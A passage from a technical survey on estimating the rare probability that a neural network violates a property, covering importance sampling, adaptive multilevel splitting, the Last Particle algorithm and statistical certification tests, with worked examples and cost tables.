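In the first stage, Deep-PrAE collects inputs by any convenient method, such as cross-entropy, and runs the system to label them. It trains a small ReLU network to separate violating from safe inputs, then adjusts the network's cut-off until every input the network labels safe lies inside the union of boxes. The set of inputs labeled violating then includes every true violation. In the second stage, the cutting-plane loop finds the dominating points of this set, and importance sampling estimates the set's probability, which is at least p.

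Arief and colleagues prove that the result falls below p by more than a chosen fraction ε with probability at most a chosen δ. The required number of draws grows only polynomially in log(1/p). The theorem assumes monotonicity and technical conditions on the input distribution, which the normal distribution meets. It still holds if the learned network is poor, but the bound is then loose.

In the two-input test, using the region outside the boxes directly, without a network, gave 64 dominating points because the region's edge is ragged, while the learned network gave only two. At the rarest setting, the relative error was above 500% for the boxes and about 40% for Deep-PrAE. In another test, the violating set was everything outside a ball in five dimensions, which has infinitely many dominating points. At p ≈ 1.18 × 10⁻⁸, cross-entropy with mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normals underestimated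 the probability, while the Deep-PrAE bounds stayed above the true value. A third test estimated the probability that a ten-step random walk crosses a given level. The bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability, and their relative error fell below 5% with 30,000 draws in total, while plain sampling still had a relative error of 15% after a million.

A bound 2.5 times too high is often good enough for deciding whether p is below some p_c. The main limitation is the monotonicity assumption, which suits inputs that measure severity but not pixels, because making a pixel brighter doesn't consistently bring an image closer to misclassification. The bound also loosens as the number of inputs, d, grows. One error term in the analysis of how far the learned set overshoots shrinks roughly as the d-th root of log(n)/n, where n is the number of first-stage examples. Ignoring constants, a million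 examples reduce that term to about 0.1 with five inputs, but only to 0.99 with 784.

Since an upper bound does not suit every purpose, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) introduces Deep IS, which also uses a deep neural network to build the proposal distribution. Deep IS is reportedly 43 times more efficient than plain sampling, which is useful for a slow driving simulator but far from enough for p = 10⁻⁹ when each run takes milliseconds.

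### Proposals centred on adversarial attacks

For normally distributed noise around an image, the most probable violating input is the nearest one. Many adversarial attacks find a nearby misclassified image by following the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. A single gradient calculation covers all the pixels, so an attack can find the direction that random search can't find in high dimension, with far less computation than a mixed-integer program.

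Structural engineers have long used the nearest failing point in a cruder way. The first-order reliability method, FORM, replaces the boundary of the failing set with a plane through that point. If the point lies at distance β from the centre, in units where the noise is standard normal, FORM estimates p as P(Z ≥ β). For β = 6 and a flat boundary, this gives 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ without any sampling. The second-order method, SORM, also allows for curvature. Renganathan and Booth note that both methods lose accuracy when the boundary is strongly curved or the failing set has several parts. Importance sampling can start from the same point, but it runs the actual network on every draw instead of relying on the approximation. A curved boundary therefore requires more draws but does not bias the estimate.

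Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to guide the importance-sampling proposal towards vulnerable regions. They compared the method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling on MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 3,072 input values each), and report accurate estimates for a variety of models on both. Both datasets have far more inputs than any of the dominating-point or Deep-PrAE tests above, so the results are evidence against the claim that importance sampling always fails in high dimension.

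Tit and Furon acknowledge two limits. First, the estimate depends on the quality of the attack, and unlike the cutting-plane loop, an attack does not prove that it has found the nearest violating input or all the relevant ones. Second, the method can't handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet photographs, which classifiers usually read as 150,528 input values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours).

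The divergence formula may explain why the larger images are so much harder. Where the boundary is curved, violating inputs spread out a little differently from π₀ in many directions, and a proposal that only shifts the mean does not match this difference in spread. If the mismatch is a 1% error in the standard deviation of every input, it multiplies e^D by about 1.35 at 3,072 inputs, which is negligible, but by 2.7 million at 150,528 inputs.

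## Adaptive multilevel splitting: reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting starts with ordinary draws from π₀, keeps the ones with the highest scores, copies them, and moves the copies at random so that they spread out. Repeating these steps brings the whole population closer to violation, and the product of the fractions kept at each stage is an estimate of p. The method needs no proposal distribution or weights, so small mismatches can't multiply across thousands of inputs as they do in importance sampling.

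### From particle physics to subset simulation

The idea dates from 1951, when physicists were studying particle transmission through thick shields. Almost no simulated particle gets through such a shield, so Kahn and Harris proposed splitting a particle in two whenever it entered a more important region, such as one deeper in the shield. Each copy carried half the original's weight and then moved independently.

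The number of copies made at each crossing determines whether the expected population shrinks, grows or stays level. Suppose a particle at one threshold has a 10% chance of reaching the next, and there are twelve thresholds. With two copies per crossing, the expected population shrinks by a factor of five at each stage, and almost every run dies out. With twenty copies, it doubles at each stage and ends up 4,096 times as large. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) proved in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that, for a class of random processes, the best number is about one over the chance of success, which is ten here. On average, one of the ten copies then reaches the next threshold, so the population stays level.

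These methods rely on copies behaving differently after they are made. Two copies of a particle halfway through a shield will scatter differently, but a network gives two copies of an image the same score. Structural engineers had the same difficulty with buildings, because a fixed set of loads and material strengths determines whether a building fails. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, made the copies differ by applying small random changes that kept them a fair sample of the inputs above the current threshold. They tested the method on a model of a five-storey building in an earthquake. Engineers still call it subset simulation, while statisticians usually call it multilevel splitting.

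### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Choose a rising sequence of levels for the score, ending at the value where violations begin:

−∞ = L₀ < L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0

An input that scores at least L_k also scores at least L_(k−1), so for each k

P( s(X) ≥ L_k ) = P( s(X) ≥ L_(k−1) ) × P( s(X) ≥ L_k | s(X) ≥ L_(k−1) )

Applying this from the last level back to the first gives the splitting identity:

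p = product over k = 1, …, K of P( s(X) ≥ L_k | s(X) ≥ L_(k−1) )

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates the idea of splitting with coin flips. The chance of forty heads in a row is 2⁻⁴⁰, about 10⁻¹². Without knowing that a coin lands heads half the time, estimating this chance directly to within 10% would take about 10¹⁴ sequences of forty flips. But the probability is also a product of forty factors, each the chance that the next flip is heads given that all the earlier ones were. Estimating each factor from 4,000 flips gives the same precision with 160,000 flips in total.

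For a network, someone has to choose the levels. The conditional probability between two neighbouring levels is small and hard to estimate if they are far apart, while spacing all the levels closely requires many stages. For a given number of levels, the error is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal, but placing the levels that way in advance would require knowing the distribution of the scores out to the rare event.

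Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMLS) instead chooses each level during the run, using the scores of the current population. With a target fraction of 10%, each level is the score at which the top tenth begins. Although these levels depend on chance, Cérou and Guyader (2014) proved in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that, under mild conditions, the error converges to that of fixed levels in the best positions as the population grows. The only extra computation is sorting the scores.

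### The algorithm

Webb and colleagues adapted AMLS to neural networks. The user chooses the number of particles N, the fraction to keep ρ, the number of Markov moves per refresh M, and a stopping threshold P_min.

1. Draw N particles independently from π₀ and set the running estimate to 1.
2. Run the network on each particle to get its score, and sort the scores. Set the level L to the score that ranks ρN from the top, or to 0 if that score is above 0.
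3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles with s(x) ≥ L.
4. If the running estimate is now below P_min, stop and return zero.
5. Discard the particles below L. Draw N particles at random, with replacement, from the survivors.
6. Apply M Markov moves to each particle separately. Each move preserves the distribution of π₀ restricted to inputs with s(x) ≥ L.
7. If L = 0, stop and return the running estimate, along with the particles. Otherwise go back to step 2.

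If no two particles have the same score, every factor except the last equals ρ, so the estimate is ρ^(K−1) times the fraction of last-stage particles that violate the property.

In the one-input example from the previous section, x is standard normal and violates when x ≥ 6. With ρ = 0.1 and sampling noise ignored, the top tenth of the first population begins at x = 1.28. After the refresh, the particles follow the normal distribution restricted to x ≥ 1.28, and the top tenth of those begins at 2.33. The later levels are 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 5.998. After the final refresh, 98.7% of the particles lie beyond 6, so the estimate is 10⁻⁹ × 0.987 = 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding 783 more inputs that don't affect the score would affect only the Markov moves. The levels would stay the same because they depend only on how the scores are distributed.

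A successful run also produces a population of violating inputs, distributed roughly like violating inputs drawn from π₀. Developers can examine these inputs or add them to the training data. The estimate can be above zero only if some particle violates the property, so a positive estimate always comes with a counterexample.

### How the Markov moves work

After step 5 with N = 10⁴ and ρ = 0.1, the population consists of about ten copies of each of 1,000 survivors. Without moves, no score could exceed the best of the original 10⁴ draws. The moves have to separate the copies while keeping the particles representative of the inputs above the level, or the next factor will be wrong.

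The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm does this in two steps. It proposes a new input x′ near the current x, drawn from a distribution g(x′ | x), such as the uniform distribution over a small box centred on x. If s(x′) < L, the particle stays where it is. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability

A(x′ | x) = min( 1, π₀(x′) g(x | x′) / ( π₀(x) g(x′ | x) ) )

When g is symmetric, as it is for the small box, it cancels. If π₀ is also uniform, the rule is to move to x′ if it is inside the permitted region and still scores at least L, and to stay put otherwise.

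To see why this preserves the distribution, take two inputs x and x′ that both score at least L. With g symmetric, the rate at which particles go from x to x′ is the density at x times the chance of proposing and accepting the move:

π₀(x) g(x′ | x) A(x′ | x) = g(x′ | x) min( π₀(x), π₀(x′) )

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so equally many particles move in each direction and the distribution stays the same. Every proposal that lands inside the region requires one run of the network, and these runs account for nearly all the computation.

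High dimension makes it hard to move a particle. Suppose 784 inputs are uniform, and a proposal changes each by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Each input stays within its range with probability 95%, but all 784 do so with probability 0.95⁷⁸⁴, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the particle would almost never move. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation* (2011) recounts that Au and Beck had observed this kind of failure, in which the original Metropolis algorithm produces a chain of very highly correlated states in high dimension. Their modified version, which *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes as component-wise, accepts or rejects the change to each input separately, then checks the score of the combined result. In the example, about 5% of the inputs would keep their old values and the rest would change.

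Webb and colleagues use a random walk with an adaptive step size. After each set of M moves, they halve a particle's step size if fewer than 23.4% of its proposals were accepted, and multiply it by 1.02 if more were. The 23.4% threshold comes from theoretical work on efficient random walks. To reduce the build-up of correlation from one level to the next, they also move every particle at each refresh, whereas an earlier version of AMLS moved only the replacements.

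### What a run costs

Take p = 10⁻¹², with ρ = 0.1, N = 10⁴ and M = 1000. Reaching it takes 12 levels, since 0.1¹² = 10⁻¹². Each refresh makes M moves for each of N particles, so the number of network runs is

N × M × K = 10⁴ × 1000 × 12 = 1.2 × 10⁸

For the precision, suppose first that the moves work perfectly and every refresh gives N independent particles. Each factor is then a plain-sampling estimate of a probability of 0.1, with relative variance (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 N) = 9/N. When independent estimates with small errors multiply, their relative variances add:

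relative error ≈ √( 12 × 9 / 10⁴ ) = 10.4%

Plain sampling needs about 10¹⁴ runs for the same precision. At 0.003 seconds per run, the speed quoted earlier for large photograph classifiers, plain sampling would take 9,500 years and splitting just over four days. Particles can go through the network in parallel, but the moves and levels must be done one after another, so even with unlimited hardware the 12 levels take 12,000 runs in sequence.

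With imperfect moves, the error is larger. Cérou and Guyader split the relative variance into the ideal part above and extra terms. The extra terms depend on how strongly a particle's position before its last refresh still affects its chance of eventually reaching violation. They vanish if the moves make the particle's new position independent of its old one, but the ideal part remains whatever moves are used.

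Imperfect moves can also bias the estimate. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the AMLS estimate is unbiased if each replacement is an independent draw from above the level and the scores have a continuous distribution. This holds for any number of particles replaced at a time, including one, as in the Last Particle algorithm of the next section. They note that Metropolis–Hastings moves introduce bias and correlation, which both shrink as the number of moves grows.

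The number of runs grows slowly as p falls. If K is the number of factors of ten in 1/p, keeping the ideal relative error at 10% takes N = 900 K particles and therefore 900 K² M runs.

| p | Levels | Particles for 10% error | Network runs, splitting with M = 1000 | Network runs, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 2,700 | 8 × 10⁶ | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 5,400 | 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 8,100 | 7 × 10⁷ | 10¹¹ |
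| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 10,800 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |

At p = 10⁻³, splitting takes about eighty times as many runs as plain sampling. The two take the same number near p = 4 × 10⁻⁶, or at a larger p if M is smaller. So whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how many moves the particles need, which is hard to predict from theory for a particular network.

### When the network may have no violations

If no input in the region violates the property, the top tenth of the scores keeps rising towards a maximum below zero, so the level never reaches zero and the algorithm runs forever. Engineers estimating the failure rate of a bridge rarely face this problem, because some load will always break the bridge, but a network can satisfy a property on every input.

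Webb and colleagues added the threshold P_min for this reason. Each level multiplies the running estimate by a number no greater than 1, so the estimate never rises. Once it is below P_min, the final estimate would be too, so the algorithm can stop and return zero. With ρ = 0.1, getting below P_min takes about one level for each factor of ten in 1/P_min.

Someone who only needs to know whether p is below a critical probability p_c can set P_min equal to p_c. For p_c = 10⁻⁹, the run then ends after at most about ten levels, whether or not violations exist. If it returns zero, the estimate would have been below P_min, but the true p can still be higher, either because of sampling error or because the particles moved towards the wrong part of the input region. A later section discusses this second failure.

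### Tests against plain sampling

The most complete test of the method used CollisionDetection, a benchmark from formal verification. Its network takes six inputs that describe the paths of two cars and classifies them as colliding or not. The network has only 40 linear units, followed by max pooling and 19 ReLU units, which is small enough for formal methods to have determined whether it satisfies each of the benchmark's 500 properties. It violates 172 of them for at least one input and satisfies each of the other 328 for every input the property covers. Webb and colleagues ran splitting on each property with N = 10⁴, ρ = 0.1 and M = 1000, with π₀ uniform over the inputs the property covers.

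Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties, including the 8 that plain sampling had missed with 10¹⁰ draws. It returned zero for the other 328, as would any method that reports a violation only after finding one. The 8 rare properties are better evidence because each probably has p below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, by the rule of three, and splitting still found violating inputs, typically in about three seconds.

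Webb and colleagues report that splitting was several orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling when violations were not rare, but this is largely because they used 10¹⁰ draws of plain sampling for every property. If p = 0.01, plain sampling needs only 10⁴ draws to get within 10%, far fewer than splitting uses.

The estimates agreed closely with plain sampling wherever plain sampling found enough violations to be reliable. For the 8 rarest properties, formal verification confirms that p is above zero but gives no value to compare with the estimate. The last column below shows that the same limit applies to the image experiments. It gives the smallest p that plain sampling could estimate to within 10% with the number of draws used.

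| Benchmark | Inputs | Particles | Largest M | Plain draws | Smallest p checked to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 6 | 10⁴ | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |
| MNIST | 784 | 10⁴ | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10⁴ | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 300 | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Webb and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took ten test images from each dataset and estimated p for a range of maximum pixel changes ε. As ε decreased, the estimated p fell smoothly to values far too small for plain sampling to estimate. At the larger values of p, the two methods agreed. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, compared with about twenty for plain sampling.

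The CIFAR-100 experiment used a much larger network, a DenseNet with about two million parameters, and only 300 particles fitted in memory at once. Splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate, and its estimates again agreed with those from plain sampling, which took about an hour. With 300 particles, the ideal relative error at p = 10⁻¹² is 60%, so a single run gives little more than the order of magnitude.

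For probabilities too small for plain sampling to estimate, the only check was to increase M and see whether the estimate settled. For MNIST, the estimate was acceptable at M = 250 and highly accurate at M = 1000. CIFAR-10, with about four times as many inputs, needed more moves for similar accuracy, and on all the image benchmarks the rarest violations needed the most moves. An estimate that stops changing as M grows is good evidence that the copies are separating properly. But this check has no independent estimate to compare against, and particles that never approach a violating region at M = 250 may also fail to reach it at M = 2000.

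### Sensitivity to the settings

In the ideal calculation, the choice of ρ has little effect on the number of network runs. Estimating p = 10⁻¹² with a relative error of 10% takes 1.3 × 10⁸ runs with ρ = 0.1, 1.2 × 10⁸ with ρ = 0.25 and 1.6 × 10⁸ with ρ = 0.5. Keeping more particles makes each factor more precise but requires more levels. Zuev notes that 0.1 is a common choice in engineering.

Webb and colleagues tried all three values of ρ on CollisionDetection, with M at 100, 250 and 1000. They compared only properties with p above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, for which 10¹⁰ plain draws produce over 3,000 violations and give p to within 2%. At ρ = 0.1 the estimates were close to the true values and hardly depended on M. At 0.25 and 0.5 they were noticeably biased for the rarer properties and depended strongly on M, probably because a larger ρ means more levels, and so more refreshes at which imperfect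 moves can distort the population. Even these biases were small compared with the differences in p between properties.

Changing N from 10³ to 10⁵ made no discernible difference to estimates averaged over repeated runs. This is consistent with the formula, in which the relative error shrinks as 1/√N, because averaging removes most of the random scatter and leaves the bias. A single run still has that scatter, and at p = 3 × 10⁻⁷ its ideal relative error is about 24% for N = 10³ and 2.4% for N = 10⁵.

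Few moves were enough for a network with six inputs, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that larger networks need more. The practical course is to double M until the estimate stops changing, and to count those trial runs in the total compute.

### Comparison with certificates during robust training

Splitting can also track a network's violation probability during training. Wong and Kolter (2018) introduced a training method that computes an outer bound on everything the network could output when the pixels change by at most ε, and minimises the worst case within that bound. If the worst case still has the right label, this certifies that no violation exists within ε of that image. If not, the image may still be robust, because the bound includes outputs that the network can't produce.

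Webb and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with ordinary training, then for 100 more with Wong and Kolter's method, raising the training ε from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 of those. At intervals they estimated p for 50 test images at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with P_min set to e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

At ε = 0.1, the size the training was designed for, p was already negligible for most images before robust training began, though one image still had measurable violations at the end. At ε = 0.2, robust training lowered p. At ε = 0.3, it lowered p for about 20 epochs, but then p started to rise again, so training against small changes eventually made the network less robust to large ones.

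They also compared the share of the 50 images that had a certificate with the share for which splitting returned zero. The certified share is a lower limit on the share of robust images. The splitting share is an upper limit, because splitting returns zero for every robust image and may also return zero for some that are not robust. Splitting did not run out of graphics memory, but the certificate computation did, even on this small network, at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, and at ε = 0.1 during the first 31 epochs of robust training.

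Webb and colleagues point out that lowering P_min makes the upper limit tighter, and e⁻²⁵⁰ looks low enough to rule out almost anything. On images it isn't. Suppose the network fails everywhere inside a box that covers a fraction f of each pixel's permitted range. Under uniform π₀, this box has probability f⁷⁸⁴. Setting that equal to e⁻²⁵⁰ gives

f = e^(−250/784) = 0.727

Even if every input in a box spanning 72% of each pixel's permitted range violated the property, p could still be below P_min, and splitting would then return zero however accurately it estimated p. A box spanning half of each range has probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

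| Inputs | Share of each range spanned by a box of probability e⁻²⁵⁰ |
|---|---|
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 784 (MNIST) | 72.7% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 92.2% |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 99.8% |

With five inputs, the same P_min corresponds to a box narrower than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so an accurate estimate below e⁻²⁵⁰ would practically rule out any violating box. For images, however, violations can extend over most of every pixel's range even when p is extremely small.

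### Calibrating a cheaper estimate: ACE

Splitting must be rerun for each image, which takes a lot of computation for a whole class of images. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set out to estimate the share of all realistic images whose local violation probability is at most t, for a range of values of t. They used a program that could generate as many human-like handwritten characters as they wanted, at 28 × 28 pixels. Their method, ACE (AMLS-calibrated estimation), runs splitting on a few of the images and predicts p for the rest.

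The prediction uses the average μ and standard deviation σ of the score over 200 randomly perturbed copies of an image. If the scores are normally distributed, then

p = P( Z ≥ −μ/σ )

where Z is standard normal. An image whose copies have an average score of −12 and a standard deviation of 2 would have p = P(Z ≥ 6) = 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though none of the 200 copies came close to a violation. The justification is that for small perturbations the score changes by approximately a weighted sum of the changes to hundreds of pixels, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. The approximation gets worse as the perturbations grow, and it is least reliable in the far tail, which is exactly where p lies.

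ACE corrects for this with splitting. It uses AMLS to estimate p for a random subset of the images, then fits a straight line relating the logarithm of that estimate to the logarithm of the normal prediction. It uses the line to adjust the predictions for the other images. The splitting runs are small, with 200 particles, ten moves per refresh and at most 20 levels, so they need at most about 40,000 network evaluations per image.

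Li and colleagues compared ACE with plain sampling and with splitting alone, repeating each experiment 30 times. The last three columns give the estimated share of images with p at most t, followed by the standard deviation over the repetitions.

| Method | Images | Images given splitting | Seconds | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | none | 7,357 | 96.7% ± 4.5 | none | none |
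| Splitting alone | 70 | 70 | 7,262 | 94.9% ± 2.7 | 87.6% ± 3.5 | 76.4% ± 4.7 |
| ACE | 100 | 20 | 2,173 | 95.2% ± 2.4 | 86.7% ± 4.4 | 74.0% ± 6.7 |
| ACE | 800 | 60 | 6,878 | 95.0% ± 0.4 | 86.4% ± 0.9 | 73.5% ± 2.8 |

ACE covered 800 images in slightly less time than splitting took on 70, and reduced the standard deviation at t = 10⁻¹⁰ from 3.5 percentage points to 0.9. Most of this improvement comes from having more images. If 87.6% of all images pass, the share that passes in a random sample of 70 has a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, even if every p is known exactly.

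For that reason the standard deviations are weak evidence of whether the individual values of p are right. Li and colleagues argue that a smaller standard deviation means greater accuracy because all the methods are unbiased. But ten Markov moves may leave the copies close together on images with 784 pixels. Webb and colleagues needed at least 250 moves for acceptable accuracy on MNIST, whose images are that size. Predictions from a fitted line are not guaranteed to be unbiased either. The true values required too much computation, so Li and colleagues judged the predictions against further AMLS estimates, which would share any error in the splitting runs used for calibration.

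The errors matter less for ACE's purpose than they would for a single image. Even with perfect moves, 200 particles give a relative error of about 80% at p = 10⁻¹⁵, but that rarely changes which side of a threshold an image falls on when p varies over many powers of ten across images. Unusual images are a greater risk, because two images with the same μ and σ get the same prediction even if one has a pocket of violations that 200 random copies would miss.

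## What a splitting estimate can claim with confidence

The error formulas given so far for splitting are approximations for large populations. If the algorithm replaces only one particle at a time and the Markov moves work perfectly, the exact distribution of the estimate is known for any population size. This distribution gives confidence intervals for p and a test of whether p is below a critical probability p_c. Real Markov moves are imperfect, so the intervals and the test rely on an assumption that is hard to check.

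### The Last Particle algorithm

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber introduced this version, the Last Particle algorithm, in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (2011). They were studying digital watermarks, hidden marks that disc players use to detect and block copied films. A player that wrongly detects a mark blocks a legitimate disc. Manufacturers had claimed false-alarm rates of 10⁻¹², far too low to check by plain sampling. The algorithm has three steps.

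1. Draw N particles independently from π₀ and compute their scores.
2. Set the level L to the lowest score in the population. If L ≥ 0, every particle violates the property, so stop.
3. Discard the lowest particle. Copy one of the others at random and apply M Markov moves to the copy, rejecting any move to a score of L or below. Add one to the step count k and go back to step 2.

Each replacement discards one particle in N, so it multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. After k replacements the estimate is

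p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^k

The theory assumes perfect resampling, meaning each replacement is an independent draw from π₀ restricted to scores above L. It also assumes the scores have a continuous distribution, so ties never occur.

### Why the number of steps follows a Poisson law

Define the depth of a level ℓ as

Λ(ℓ) = −log P( s(X) ≥ ℓ )

using natural logarithms. Depth is zero for a level that every input reaches, and it grows as the level gets harder to reach. The score at which violations begin has depth log(1/p).

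For a random input X, the probability that another random input scores at least as high is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The depth of X is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The N initial particles have independent depths, and the depth of the first level is the smallest of these, which is exponentially distributed with mean 1/N.

Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the extra depth of a particle that lies deeper than the first level is again exponential with mean 1. After a perfect replacement, all N particles have independent extra depths with this distribution, and the argument repeats. The gaps between successive levels are therefore independent exponential variables with mean 1/N, so the levels form a Poisson process of rate N. The number of steps k is the number of levels before depth log(1/p), so it has a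 Poisson distribution with mean N log(1/p).

In the earlier one-input example, where p = 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, the number of steps k with N = 100 has mean 2,074 and standard deviation 46. A run that takes 2,100 steps gives p̂ = 0.99²¹⁰⁰ = 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The distribution of k does not depend on the number of inputs or the shape of the violating set, so it would be the same for an image classifier with the same p.

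### The error of the estimate

If k is Poisson with mean λ, the average of aᵏ is e^(λ(a − 1)). Putting a = 1 − 1/N and λ = N log(1/p) gives

E[p̂] = e^(−log(1/p)) = p

so the estimate is unbiased. Putting a = (1 − 1/N)² gives E[p̂²] = p^(2 − 1/N), and therefore

relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ log(1/p) / N

The approximation holds when N is much larger than log(1/p). *Estimation de quantiles extrêmes et de probabilités d’événements rares* (2010), a conference paper by the same three researchers, gives the general formula for the j-th moment, E[p̂ʲ] = p^(N(1 − (1 − 1/N)ʲ)). Plain sampling with N draws has a relative variance of about 1/(Np), so splitting replaces the factor 1/p with log(1/p).

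For a confidence interval, note that log p̂ is close to −k/N. When its mean is large, a Poisson variable is roughly normal with variance equal to its mean. So log p̂ is roughly normal around log p with variance log(1/p)/N, and the 95% interval is

p̂ e^(−1.96 √(log(1/p̂)/N)) ≤ p ≤ p̂ e^(+1.96 √(log(1/p̂)/N))

For N = 100 and an estimate p̂ = 10⁻¹², log(1/p̂) is 27.6. The square root of 27.6/100 is 0.526, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives an exponent of 1.03. Since e^1.03 = 2.8, the interval runs from 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ to 2.8 × 10⁻¹². Guyader and colleagues also give a version with small corrections for finite N, which lowers both ends of the interval by about 2% in this example.

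| Particles N | Average steps at p = 10⁻¹² | Relative error | 95% interval, factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 276 | 385% | 26 |
| 100 | 2,763 | 56% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 27,631 | 17% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 276,310 | 5% | 1.1 |

Conversely, the same process can estimate the score that a random input exceeds with a given probability, such as 10⁻⁹. That score has depth 20.7, so with N = 100 the run should stop after about 2,072 steps and report the current level. Under the Poisson distribution, the right step lies between 1,983 and 2,162 with 95% confidence, and the levels at those steps form an interval for the score. A developer can then see how far below zero the scores still are at that probability, even if the run never reaches a violation.

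### Cost and parallel computing

Bréhier and colleagues analyzed the idealized algorithm and showed that, for large populations, replacing one particle at a time is best for both variance and total computation. For a relative error of 10% at p = 10⁻¹², the Last Particle algorithm needs 2,763 particles and about 76,000 replacements. Keeping the top tenth at each level needs 10,800 particles and 130,000 refreshes. Each replacement or refresh takes M moves.

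But the replacements happen one after another. With M = 1000, that means 76 million network runs in sequence, compared with 12,000 when the algorithm refreshes the whole population at each of 12 levels. On a graphics processor, which runs thousands of inputs at once, refreshing the whole population will usually finish much sooner. *Moving Particles* (2014) proves that, under perfect resampling, each particle moves upwards as an independent Poisson process and needs log(1/p) replacements on average, or about 28 at p = 10⁻¹², so in principle separate machines could each handle one particle. This is harder with Markov moves, because a replacement needs a starting point above the current level, which normally comes from another particle.

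### A test with a chosen error rate

Someone deciding whether to accept a network may need only a yes or no. Tit and colleagues built a test for this on the Last Particle algorithm. The user chooses a threshold p_c and an error rate α, the largest acceptable chance of certifying a network whose violation probability is p_c or higher. The test calculates a step limit m from p_c, α and N, then runs the algorithm. If the lowest score passes zero within m steps, the test stops, does not certify the network and returns an estimate of p. If the first m levels are all below zero, it certifies the network.

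The m-th level is below zero exactly when the Poisson process produces at least m levels before depth log(1/p). The depth of the m-th level is a sum of m exponential variables, which has a gamma distribution, so

P(certificate) = P( Poisson(N log(1/p)) ≥ m ) = (1/(m − 1)!) ∫ from 0 to N log(1/p) of t^(m−1) e^(−t) dt

This probability falls as p rises, so among networks with p ≥ p_c, those with p = p_c are the most likely to be wrongly certified. The test uses the smallest m that keeps the probability at or below α when p = p_c.

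With N = 2 and p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, the Poisson mean is 2 × 23.03 = 46.05. The count reaches 55 with probability 10.9% and 56 with probability 8.5%, so α = 0.1 requires m = 56, the value Tit and colleagues list. The integrals in their paper have the exponent m where it should be m − 1. Used as printed, they would give m = 55 and a true error rate of 10.9%, but the published step limits match the correct formula.

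| N | p_c | m at α = 0.1 | m at α = 0.01 | m at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 56 | 64 | 69 |
| 2 | 10⁻³⁰ | 154 | 167 | 177 |
| 20 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 489 | 512 | 529 |
| 20 | 10⁻³⁰ | 1,430 | 1,470 | 1,499 |

At 40 moves per step, 56 steps take 2,240 network runs. Plain sampling would need 2.3 × 10¹⁰ draws with no violations to make the same claim at the same error rate, about ten million times as many.

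The number of runs grows only with log(1/p_c) because each step adds 1/N to the depth on average, however deep the population is. Going from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁻³⁰ takes about 2.3 N steps, the same as going from 1 to 0.1. The total is about N log(1/p_c), plus a margin for chance that grows with the square root of that number. The earlier minimum of about 3/p_c draws doesn't apply because this test compares scores and concentrates its runs on high-scoring inputs.

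Unlike plain sampling, splitting depends on its particles fairly representing all inputs above each level. A certificate at p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ rests on about two thousand inputs, which support such a strong claim only if this condition holds.

### How many particles the test needs

Tit and colleagues use only two particles in most experiments. As an estimate of p this would be useless, since the relative error at p = 10⁻¹⁰ would be √(10⁵ − 1), or about 32,000%. The test still keeps its error rate, because m takes the scatter into account, but it often refuses networks that are only moderately better than p_c. The Poisson formula gives the chance of a certificate for p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 0.1:

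| True p | N = 2, m = 56 | N = 20, m = 489 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 24% | 79% |
| 10⁻¹² | 48% | 99.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 95% | almost 100% |

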